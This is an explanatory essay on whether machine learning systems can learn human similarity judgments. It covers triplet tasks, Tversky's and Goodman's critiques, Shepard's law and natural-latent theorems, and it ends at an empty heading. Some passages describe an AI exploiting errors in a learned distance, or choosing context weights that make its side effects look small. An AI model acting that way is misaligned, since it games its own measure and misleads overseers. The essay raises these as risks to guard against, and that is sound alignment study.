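# Can machine learning systems learn human-concept distances, and how could anyone verify it?

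## What a human-concept distance is and why it is wanted

When asked which of a dog, a fish and a truck is least like the other two, most people will pick the truck. A dog and a fish do not look much alike, but both are animals, and most people give that more weight than appearance. A human-concept distance expresses such judgments as a number for any two things, which is small when people think of them as alike and large when they do not. The distance from dog to fish is therefore smaller than the distance from dog to truck.

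Machine learning systems also compute similarities, which can differ from human ones. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision models capture the similarity between close relatives, such as two breeds of dog, much more systematically than broader relations, such as that between dogs and fish. One standard image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the pictures shared textures, colors or backgrounds.

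Several proposals in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, depend on a human-concept distance. An AI system told to disturb the world as little as possible needs a measure of how far apart two states of the world are. A proof that small changes to a picture cannot fool an image classifier needs a definition of "small". In each case the designers have a particular human-concept distance in mind, called the intended metric. Researchers disagree about whether machine learning systems can learn this metric and how anyone could verify that they had.

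### Terms and measurements

In mathematics, a distance is a metric only if it obeys certain axioms. It is never negative, and it is zero only between a thing and itself. It is the same from x to y as from y to x. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through a third point never shortens the trip. *The Blessing of Distance* (2012) gives the example of a king on a chessboard, for whom the distance between two squares is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. To go three columns across and two rows up, the king needs three moves. He needs three to come back, and stopping on the way saves no moves. Human-concept distances may not obey these axioms. The psychologist Amos Tversky attacked the axioms as a description of human similarity, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the idea of similarity itself, but the word "distance" is convenient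 and is still used.

A model's representation of an input is the set of internal numbers it computes for that input. An embedding is a list of numbers that places an item at a point in a space, where one can measure its distance from other points. Embeddings can come from a model's representations or from people. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) recounts that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed to recover human representations by collecting similarity judgments and finding item positions that fit those judgments.

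Both people and models can answer an odd-one-out triplet such as dog, fish and truck. A person picks the odd one out. For a neural network, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* takes the dot product of each pair of representations, multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining item is the odd one out.

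A toy model might describe each photograph with only two numbers, one for how animal-like the thing is and one for how much road is in the picture. With dog (3, 1), fish (2, 0) and truck (0, 3), the dot products are 6 for dog and fish, 3 for dog and truck, and 0 for fish and truck, so the truck is the odd one out. If the road counts for more, the numbers might be dog (1, 3), fish (1, 0) and truck (0, 3). Dog and truck then score 9 and dog and fish score 1, so the model picks the fish instead.

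Researchers turn human choices into a similarity score for a pair of objects by repeating the odd-one-out question with different third objects. *From photos to sketches* defines the similarity of two objects as the share of trials containing both in which participants chose the third object as the odd one. The score therefore depends on which third objects are used. People group a dog and a fish together when the third object is a truck, but they probably pick the fish as the odd one when it is a cat. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, a complete set of judgments for 1,854 objects would take 1.06 billion answers, one for every possible triplet. However, 1.46 million were enough to fit an embedding that predicted new choices nearly as well as the noise in the answers allowed.

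Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by tabulating the dissimilarities between all pairs of items in a set, separately for each system, and then correlating the two tables. The method is attractive because, as *Representational geometry* explains, researchers don't have to work out which neuron in a brain corresponds to which unit in a network. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* correlates each candidate table with each subject's table and averages the correlations.

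People disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so no model can match every human answer. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could be expected to reach given this disagreement. For triplets, *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli* describes it as the best accuracy possible given the fraction of answers that noise has made incompatible with the rest. On the human triplets that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used, the ceiling is 66.67%, and random guessing would score 33.3%. Their model scored 61.7%, only about 5 percentage points below the ceiling.

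### The argument that distance functions are hard

Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, set out the best-known doubts about pursuing human-concept distances in the 2019 post *Distance Functions are Hard*. The post uses "distance" for any function that intuitively measures how dissimilar two things are, whether or not it is a metric. Grue_Slinky criticizes AI safety researchers' habit of reducing a problem to the need for a distance function and then feeling that they have made progress. Grue_Slinky had done this too, and uses three cases to warn others against it.

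One reason to want a human-concept distance is to evaluate counterfactuals. To judge the sentence "If Lincoln were not assassinated, he would not have been impeached", one has to consider the worlds in which Lincoln lives and pick out the closest to the actual world. Booth might have missed, Lincoln might have survived the wound, or somebody might have discovered the plot the day before. It is not obvious which of these worlds is closest. The problem is worse in mathematics, where people feel able to reason about what would follow if a deep theorem were false, although no such world is possible.

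Another human-concept distance is the similarity of algorithms. Functional decision theory, an account of rational choice, treats an agent as an algorithm that may run in several places at once. Such an agent would want to cooperate with a near-copy of itself, whether the copy is written in Java or Python. This requires a way to tell when two algorithms are nearly the same. At a 2018 workshop, Grue_Slinky and a few others spent a couple of hours on this problem. They used a standard correspondence between programs and proofs to restate it as the problem of deciding when two proofs of a theorem rest on the same ideas.

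One idea was to start from a proof A of length n and allow any edit that is small compared with n and leaves a valid proof. Such an edit should hardly change the ideas, so every proof reachable by a chain of such edits should count as similar to A. This fails if someone finds a completely different proof B that is one line long. Adding B to A is a small edit that leaves a valid proof. One can then delete A a little at a time, and each stage remains valid because B alone proves the theorem. The chain ends at B, so A and B count as similar even though they have nothing in common. Counting the total length of the edits would at least keep A and B apart, but it would still rate A with B added as almost identical to A, even though the added line contains an entirely new idea.

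The post's remaining case is adversarial examples, inputs that a model gets wrong even though they differ very slightly from ones it classifies correctly. In the classic example, the classifier GoogLeNet labeled a faintly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Some researchers try to prove that a given model has no such failures near a given input, and for that they need a formal definition of a small change. Pixel values don't provide one, because a change that is small in pixels can be large in concepts. The post's example is a picture of a somewhat dog-like cat that, with a little noise added, looks like a dog even to people who study it carefully. The researchers who made the picture admitted that it is philosophically difficult to say what such an image really shows, and assumed that a small alteration doesn't change the true class.

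Grue_Slinky also looked for evidence in the *Encyclopedia of Distances*, a reference work of more than 700 pages. Most of its applied entries were obvious given the existing mathematics, such as counting the edits that turn one string of letters into another. In the social sciences, which had little mathematics to start from, the listed distances hardly helped. This is fairly weak evidence, since Grue_Slinky admits to not having spent much time with the book, but formulas that go wrong in the way the post describes are easy to find. For example, a distance based on file compression rates two scans of the same print as almost entirely different, because the grain of the paper takes up far more data than the drawing.

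Grue_Slinky concluded, with "medium confidence", that thinking directly about distance functions would probably not solve any of the three problems. The distance people want in such cases probably depends on their values, because what they care about determines which differences count. Anyone trying to define it would then face the same difficulty as in the alignment problem.

### What the replies changed

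One commenter instead concluded from the examples that hand-coding is brittle. Nobody can write a formula for how alike two faces are, but face recognition systems successfully learn such a distance from photographs. Grue_Slinky largely accepted this and narrowed the claim to "fully-specified distance functions". The proof about adversarial examples still seemed to need a distance that people can read and state formally. A guarantee based on a learned distance is only as good as the neural network that computes it, and that network may have adversarial examples of its own.

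The same exchange also raised the problem that a good distance is not much easier to specify than a good objective, the score that training pushes a system to improve. If the system learns the distance, its designers do not have to write a formula, but they still have to choose what it learns from. This is easier for face recognition, because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, so a correct training signal is easy to obtain. But there is no comparable fact about how far a fish is from a dog.

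One participant expected that a powerful system trained to predict large amounts of human data would acquire many of the conceptual building blocks of human values without being taught them. Another replied that adversarial examples should worry us, since concepts that look the same in a person and a machine may be very different in ways that are not obvious. The first participant attributed adversarial examples to a fixable flaw, a built-in tendency to favor the wrong patterns, and added that human brains also seem to differ in their representations, yet people still delegate work to each other. They did not settle how closely a machine's concepts must match human ones for things to go well. The answer affects how demanding a test should be.

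Others disputed that conceptual distances are value-laden. One commenter pictured a very capable AI for each possible set of goals and argued that almost all of these AIs could adopt the same metric for their thinking with almost no loss, though they could never agree on goals. Someone replied that "almost all" presupposes a weighting of the possible goals, which is itself a value judgment, if an abstract one. That reply seems right, but people who want very different things may still be able to agree in practice on how similar things are.

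It may be a mistake to look for a single best distance. Travelers sometimes need the distance by air and sometimes the travel time, and similarity between concepts also depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* asked people to judge triplets drawn from 190 object concepts under three sets of instructions: by appearance, by concept (with hints about use and function), or by the context in which the objects occur. A dog and a leash are far apart by appearance but close by context. The benchmark *Aligned Machine* (2026), which compares embedding models with human choices over text and images, likewise found that agreement varied with the kind of comparison as well as with the model. A human-concept distance is therefore defined only once its designers fix the task. This partly explains the charge that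 distances are value-laden, though the designers still have to choose the task well.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

The claim that a system has reliably learned the intended metric can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others.

Learning a human-concept distance can mean that the system is right on average over familiar inputs. Accuracy on held-out triplets from the same collection as the training triplets measures this.

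It can mean that the system still gives correct answers on unfamiliar inputs. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted in a reply to Grue_Slinky that this has many names, including transfer learning, robustness to distributional shift and out-of-distribution generalization. In a typical test, researchers train a classifier on some varieties of a category and test it on others.

It can also mean that the metric stays accurate when something optimizes against it. An AI system that uses a learned distance to keep its side effects small will search for actions that achieve its goal at a low measured distance. If the distance is badly wrong about one action in a million, the average error is negligible, but a search through a hundred million actions will find about a hundred such actions. The search will favor them if they are the easiest ways to reach the goal. Testing for this requires constructing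 inputs that exploit the metric, or searching for inputs on which two models disagree. Difficult natural photographs, a common robustness test, are not enough because nobody made them to exploit the metric being tested.

The alignment proposals mostly need the last of these, but most of the available measurements concern the first. For any piece of evidence, we should therefore ask what observation would differ if the system had learned the wrong metric.

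The triplet of dog, fish and truck does poorly by this standard, because a system that judges by animacy picks the truck as the odd one out, and so does a system that has only learned to tell metal from flesh. A triplet of live dog, live fish and stuffed toy dog does better, because a system that judges by animacy picks the toy, while one that judges by looks picks the fish.

Testing more of a model's outputs would not show whether its representations match people's. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), systems with very different representations can produce exactly the same output, as two different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. If two systems behave differently, either their representations differ or the systems turn representations into answers in different ways. The paper also warns that checks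 on output cannot show whether a model will stay aligned with people or only appears aligned within a narrow evaluation. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, even when a model comes close to the noise ceiling, this means only that the data cannot reject it, and exposing its remaining faults would take more data.

Human answers are also an imperfect standard, because people contradict themselves and make mistakes. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues acknowledge that perfect agreement with them may not always be desirable. A system could become a judgment predictor, which has learned what people will say about similarity, errors included, instead of the distance it was meant to report. On ordinary items the two give the same answers. They differ on something like the altered cat, which people call a dog but the designers, who know how the picture was made, may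 want the system to classify as a cat. To detect a judgment predictor, a tester needs cases in which people are wrong and an independent way of knowing that they are.

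## Psychological experiments on whether people share one measure of similarity

Before asking whether a machine has learned the human measure of similarity, we need to know whether people have a single measure. Psychologists have found considerable order in similarity judgments, but they have also found that people judge the same two things differently when the question or the surroundings change, and that people differ from one another.

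### Generalization and distance

If a pigeon learns that pecking at a light of one color brings food, it will also peck at lights of similar colors, though less often. Psychologists call this generalization. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that it always follows roughly the same curve. Each stimulus has a position in a "psychological space", and the probability g of generalizing from one stimulus to another falls off exponentially with the distance d between them:

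g = exp(−d)

In these units the probability is 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3.

Nobody can observe d directly. Shepard inferred it by using data on how similar or confusable stimuli are to assign them positions in a space, a method called multidimensional scaling. His version uses only the order of the similarities, so it assumes that similarity falls with distance, but the shape of the curve comes from the data. The curve was close to exponential for geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colors, which were tested in both people and pigeons. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (Cheng, 2000) reports that honeybees follow the law too. The space itself is less certain, however, and according to *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, researchers dispute whether one exists even for pure tones.

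Shepard also gave a reason to expect this curve. Suppose an animal eats a berry and falls ill. Some region of the space around the berry contains the other foods that would make it ill, but the animal does not know how large the region is. On a single dimension, a region of length s that contains the berry also contains a food at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. If the lengths have the probability density s·exp(−s), averaging over them gives exactly exp(−d), which drops steeply and then flattens. Other assumptions about the lengths typically give a similar curve.

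Most early tests used small sets of simple, artificial stimuli. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, instead used photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They took existing ratings of how similar pairs of the pictured things were, and asked another 2,406 people in the United States how likely one of a pair was to have a certain enzyme if the other had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could rely on technical knowledge. An exponential curve explained 85% of the variance in the similarity ratings for animals, 58% for fruits and 65% for vegetables. A straight line explained 78%, 44% and 51%, and a far more flexible curve explained less than one percentage point more than the exponential. Carstensen, Favila and Frankland (2025), in *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization*,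 replicated this and found the same shape for automobiles, furniture and a mixed set.

However, Shepard's law concerns the shape of the curve, so it could hold even if every person and every question had a different space. The similarities from the two questions that Marjieh and colleagues used correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Much of the shortfall is noise, because when the enzyme ratings for vegetables were split in half, the two halves barely agreed. The standard correction for such noise raises the correlations to roughly 0.86, 0.83 and 0.72. People therefore seem to use similar but not identical measures to answer the two questions.

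### Tversky's evidence against a metric

Shepard's derivation applies only to stimuli that can be represented as points in a continuous space, a limit that *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* later tried to remove. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, had already argued that lists of features describe faces, countries and personalities better than points do, and that people's judgments of how similar such things are do not obey the axioms of a metric.

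A metric has to be symmetric, but Tversky found that people's similarity judgments depend on the direction of comparison. He gave Israeli students 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China, and 3 that China is similar to North Korea. He then had two groups of 77 students rate the same pairs in opposite orders. The ratings were higher on average when the students compared the less prominent country to the more prominent one. Mistakes show the same pattern. When students compared briefly flashed letters with a standard, they mistook a simpler letter for a standard that contained it, such as F for E, 17.1% of the time. They made the reverse mistake, such as E for F, 12.4% of the time.

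Tversky explained this with a formula that he called the contrast model. If A and B are the sets of features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose f is 5 for the features that North Korea and China share, 1 for those that only North Korea has, and 4 for those that only China has, with weights θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6.

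The model also fit people's similarity judgments of ordinary objects well. Tversky had 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles and 48 others rate how similar the vehicles were. A combination of shared and distinctive features, weighted by how many people had mentioned them, had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

Tversky's example against the triangle inequality, adapted from William James, is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in 1977 because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If these distances are 1, 1 and 10, the first two add up to less than the third, which violates the inequality. Tversky did not consider this a refutation, because ratings have no natural zero and one may add a constant to all of them. Adding 8 here gives 9, 9 and 18, which satisfies the inequality, but a distance that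 needs such a large correction isn't very informative.

Similarity judgments also depend on which options people see. Tversky asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky proposed that people group the countries they see and then give more weight to the features behind the grouping. Some of the swing may just be vote-splitting, since Norway probably took votes from Sweden, but Sweden and Norway together got only 40%, less than the 49% Sweden had received alone. The effect was unusually strong for Austria, and the average shift over twenty such sets was 9 percentage points.

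Vote-splitting can't explain another of his experiments, in which people rated pairs of neighboring countries for similarity. They gave higher ratings on average when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. Presumably people notice that Italy and Switzerland are both European only when some of the other countries are not.

People do not always treat "similar" and "different" as opposites. In one of Tversky's experiments, 67% of one group said that West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while 70% of another group said that the two Germanys were more different from each other. People knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more distinctive ones. Such cases are exceptions, since Tversky found a correlation of −0.98 between ratings of similarity and difference for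 21 other pairs of countries. He also accepted that symmetry is often a useful approximation. His evidence rules out a single metric that is exact for every question, but an approximate one may still be good enough for many purposes.

### Similar in what respect?

Nelson Goodman made a more radical objection in his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He argued that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until one specifies in what respect. At an airport check-in, for example, a bystander may group the luggage by shape and color, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers care about its destination and owner. On this view, there is no further fact about which suitcases are really alike.

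Counting all the properties that two things share does not remove the need to choose a respect in which to compare them, because every pair shares the same number. Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling" theorem shows this. If we identify each property with the set of things that have it, there are 2³ = 8 possible properties for a dog, a fish and a truck. The dog and the fish are together in exactly two of these sets, the set of all three things and the set of just those two, which might stand for being an animal. The dog and the truck are also together in exactly two, the set of all three and the set of just those two, which might stand for being a common sight on roads. The same goes for the fish and the truck. With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ possible properties, so by this count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

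The theorem shows that some properties must count more than others and that logic alone doesn't supply the weights, but it doesn't show that human similarity is arbitrary. In Tversky's formula, f supplies these weights, but it needs a list of features to weight. *On the similarity of features* objects that people identify the features by judging similarity. For example, a finch and a penguin share the feature "wings" only if one already regards a flying wing and a flipper-like wing as the same sort of thing.

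### Distances with adjustable weights

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky proposed a model that keeps the geometry but lets the weights change. Each item has a fixed position on several dimensions, and the context determines how much attention each dimension gets. For dimensions that people can attend to separately, such as size and angle, the distance is

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

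where the weights w add up to 1. Similarity is then an exponential function of distance, as in Shepard's law.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Suppose the two dimensions are how much animal and how much vehicle each picture contains, so that the dog is at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (1, 1). With a weight of 0.3 on animals and 0.7 on vehicles, the cart is 0.7 from the dog and 0.3 from the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. Swapping the weights makes the canoe the odd one out, because the cart is then 0.3 from the dog and 0.7 from the canoe.

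People shown these pictures with a deer picked the ones most like the deer. Born and colleagues converted these choices into odd-one-out answers, which made the canoe the odd one out. Pictures that resemble the deer may not seem similar to each other when the deer is present, so the example is only suggestive. Born and colleagues also built this kind of context-dependence into models, which improved the models' predictions.

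Changing weights can also explain Tversky's three countries. If the dimensions are geography and politics, Jamaica could be at (0, 0), Cuba at (1, 9) and Russia at (10, 10). The distance from Jamaica to Cuba is 1 if people consider only geography, and the distance from Cuba to Russia is 1 if they consider only politics. Jamaica and Russia are 10 apart for any weights that sum to 1. The triangle inequality fails here because the comparisons use different weights, but it holds whenever the weights stay fixed. With equal weights, the three distances are 5, 5 and 10.

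Asymmetry is harder to explain this way because a weighted distance is still the same in both directions. Nosofsky later attributed many asymmetries to biases toward particular items, such as a tendency to give the more prominent item as an answer. This would leave the underlying distance symmetric.

If the weights could change freely with every judgment, the model could fit almost anything, but Nosofsky's tests were stricter. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, he worked out a single layout from people's confusions among 16 simple stimuli, then used it to predict how people would sort the same stimuli in four categorization tasks. The predictions were accurate as long as the weights could differ between tasks. This is good evidence for a stable space with shifting attention, at least for stimuli that vary on a few obvious dimensions.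 Everyday objects vary on many more, and each additional weight makes the model harder to refute.

### How far individuals differ

Most of these experiments average the answers of many people, which could hide large differences between individuals. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for such differences among 1,799 Americans. Each participant had one target, either an animal such as a finch or a politician, and repeatedly chose which of two other animals or politicians was more similar to it. Participants saw every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two different people agreed only 50% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the concept.

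The 50% and 33% figures probably measure something other than plain agreement, such as agreement corrected for chance. If a share p of people give one of two possible answers, two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%, so plain agreement can't be as low as 33% for any concept. The 88% may be too high as a measure of how stable concepts are, since people could remember their answers from earlier in the session.

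The paper's other analysis, which does not depend on the 50% figure, sorts people into groups that gave similar answers, allowing for inconsistency within each person and preferring fewer groups. With samples of up to 100 people per word, Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. A second experiment, with yes-or-no questions about features, found similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. People in different groups can still agree on most questions, so these results are evidence that people differ, but not that they fail to understand each other. Participants mostly failed to notice the differences, and tended to expect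 about two-thirds of others to agree with them even on questions where hardly anyone did.

Studies using other methods also find disagreement. In *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon*, participants arranged words by meaning, and the similarity tables of any two participants correlated at only 0.235 on average, though some of the disagreement must be noise. People can disagree about clear cases as well as ambiguous ones. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, had people adjust cartoon faces to look happy, sad or ambiguous, and asked others to rate the faces. Raters disagreed most about whether the ambiguous faces showed positive or negative emotion. But when they rated how happy a face looked, they disagreed more about the clearly happy faces than about the ambiguous ones.

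There is also evidence that people's similarity judgments have a lot in common. Martin Hebart and colleagues fitted one embedding to odd-one-out choices pooled from many people. The commentary *How the mind sees the world* describes the result as a shared mental representation built on a small number of meaningful dimensions. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports that adding more choices to the pool improved the embedding's predictions for seven of eight separate sets of similarity ratings, which came from other people and used different tasks or images.

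Individuals can disagree even when a pooled embedding comes close to the noise ceiling. On a given triplet, two-thirds of the pooled answers might be "truck" and the rest "fish" either because each person picks the truck two-thirds of the time, or because two-thirds of people always pick the truck and the rest always pick the fish. The pooled answers and the ceiling would look the same in both cases, but in the second, a model fitted to each person could be right every time. Only repeated answers from the same people can distinguish the two cases, so a ceiling based on pooled answers may count real differences between people as noise.

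### What a learner could aim at

The average person's judgments are the easiest target for a system to learn, because data from many people are plentiful and averaging removes noise. But the average may not match any real person's judgments, a warning that Marti and colleagues trace to a 1963 paper by Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick. Suppose half of all people put a weight of 0.9 on animals and 0.1 on vehicles, and the other half do the reverse. On average, the horse and cart is then 0.5 from both the dog and the canoe, so the averaged distances can't settle which is closer, even though every person in the example would find the choice easy.

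A learner could be trained to match one person's distance instead. This avoids blending incompatible views, but the designers have to decide whose distance to use, and collecting the ratings is laborious. A set of 120 pictures has 7,140 pairs. Participants in the enzyme experiment gave at most 200 ratings each, so one person would need 36 such sessions to rate every pair once. The result would still depend on context, because an individual's attention shifts too.

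The best-supported target is probably a family of distances, with dimensions that people largely share and weights that depend on the context and, where necessary, on the person. Explicit instructions can specify the context, as when experimenters ask people to judge by appearance or by use. Without such instructions, the system has to infer which weights people would want. This creates a new risk, because a system with an incentive to make its side effects look small would benefit from weights that ignore them.

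A family of distances is also harder to test, because a wrong answer in one context may be right in another, so testers should fix the context before they see the answers. They can also look for judgments that no reasonable weighting would produce. In the example of the dog, the canoe and the horse and cart, the odd one out can be the dog or the canoe but never the horse and cart, because the dog and the canoe are the farthest apart whenever both weights are positive.

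## Theoretical arguments on whether predictive learning yields human concepts

People seem to judge similarity along largely shared dimensions, which they weight differently depending on the context. A machine learning system might learn the same dimensions without being trained on similarity judgments, because distinguishing animals from vehicles, for example, helps it predict its data. If human concepts are useful to any good predictor, a trained system might already have them. Theorists disagree about whether this will happen and for which concepts.

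### One best way to organize the data

Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, suggested that for a given task and kind of data, there is an optimal way to organize the data, and that learners will tend to find it. People and AI systems might then form similar concepts even if they learn by very different methods. An AI told to stay inside a box would then understand roughly what its operators meant by "inside".

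Systems that learn from text offered some support for the idea that predictive learning yields human concepts. In their word embeddings, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen", although nobody programmed in a dimension for gender. But as Sotala acknowledged, these systems learn from sentences that people wrote, so they may simply be copying how people divide up the world.

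The commenter jacob_cannell thought that the idea followed from optimality. Given the data, the goal and the limits on computation, there is only one best solution, apart from different encodings of it, so learners that come close to it have little room to differ. As an example, Cannell pointed out that an early stage of visual processing in the brain and the first stage of most layered artificial vision systems trained on natural images both learn to detect striped patterns at particular angles.

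Accurate prediction does not guarantee that a system has learned human concepts, because several solutions can tie for best. If every animal in a set of labeled photographs is made of flesh and every vehicle of metal, a system can sort the photographs perfectly by testing for animals or by testing for flesh. The two tests give different answers for a steak, which is flesh but not an animal. More varied data would break the tie only if they included a case like the steak.

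Sotala replied that even if there were a single best way to organize concepts, human and machine concepts would be alike only if it were best for both brain cells and digital computers, and if the human brain had come close to it. People combine sight and touch in a nearly statistically optimal way, but Sotala expected the brain to do worse at recent pursuits such as abstract mathematics. Another commenter, torekp, asked whether anyone knows which goals shaped human learning, and how much the best solution would change if an AI had different goals.

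### Abstractions that keep what is relevant far away

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, offered a reason why learners with different goals might still need the same concepts. His *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away. A tree's height makes a predictable difference to somebody across the field, but the exact positions of its molecules don't, because the random motion of the air in between hides their effects. A natural abstraction is a summary that contains everything relevant to anything far away, and that hardly changes with the exact meaning of "far away".

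The argument depends on learners having limited capacity. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest without using any concept of a tree, and finding the trees in it would require further instructions. Real systems can't pass around that much information, so Wentworth expects them to use summaries. His evidence is that in many neural networks trained only to predict, a single neuron or some other simple pattern of activity responds to trees.

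Human values may be natural in this sense even though evolution assembled them messily from many rules of thumb. Trees are messy products of evolution too, and Wentworth thought that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values in some simple way.

Getting a system to act on those values is a further step. Designers would train it on data about what people want, and hope that it scores well by using the concept of human values it already has. But such data only approximate what people want, so the system could score even better by modeling how people produced the data, errors included. It would then be something like a predictor of human judgments. The data would have to be good enough to point to the right concept but too noisy to reveal the process behind them, and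 Wentworth conceded that meeting both conditions may be impossible. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of success, and the whole path about 10%.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into theorems. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin, meaning its probability of landing heads. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world and Λ a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions. The first, mediation, requires the parts to be independent given Λ:

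P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) P(x₂ | Λ)

Λ then accounts for everything that one part reveals about the other. The second condition, redundancy, requires each part alone to determine Λ, or nearly so:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H is the entropy, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing that part, and ε is a small number. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. A thermometer in any chunk of the gas measures it, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk don't help predict those in a distant chunk.

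Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. If the first batch has 620 heads, the second will probably have a similar number. But somebody who knows the bias learns nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy approximately, because 620 heads in either batch put the bias at about 0.62, give or take 0.015. No batch determines the bias to every decimal place, so one has to round it. With coarser rounding, each batch determines the rounded value more reliably, but the two batches remain slightly dependent given that value.

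Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about both batches, and Alice's latent is natural. Bob's latent can be anything that satisfies mediation, such as a full physical description of the coin and how it is thrown. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's. In the exact case, redundancy lets one compute Alice's latent as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂), with the same result. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

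Wentworth and Lorell worked through an approximate case using the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. They assumed that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The two medians are then likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has about a 6% chance. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

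Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the entire first batch as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation, or the entire second batch. For Alice's latent to be computable from whatever Bob uses, it must be computable from each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee also assumes that the learners' predictions agree, but real systems learn from somewhat different data. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies what happens when the predictions are only close. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces observations. In one example, a two-state machine produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and a four-state machine with duplicate states produces the same sequence. Merging the duplicates turns the larger machine into the smaller one, so the two share a structure.

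Cifuentes proved that this can fail for unrestricted transducers, because some simple behaviors have implementations that do not map onto each other even approximately. The result is better for linear transducers, whose states are points in a vector space that each step transforms linearly. If their behavior is close enough to a target, the smallest such machines all map onto the smallest machine for that target, with an error proportional to the difference in behavior. A similar result holds, under mild conditions, for predictive transducers, in which the last state, action and observation fix the next state. Convergence therefore depends on both the world and how the learner models it. Experiments have found some signs of predictive transducers inside neural networks, but none has found linear ones.

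Two learners can share a latent and still measure distance differently. Suppose Alice stores a coin's bias as the probability of heads, p, and Bob stores it as the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each can compute the other's number exactly. For Alice, a coin with p = 0.9 is 0.4 from a fair coin and 0.09 from a coin with p = 0.99. For Bob, those distances are about 2.2 and 2.4, so the p = 0.9 coin is slightly closer to the fair coin. The theorem therefore does not guarantee even neighbor agreement, where two systems agree on which items are nearest to a given item.

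### Gaps between the theorems and the hypothesis

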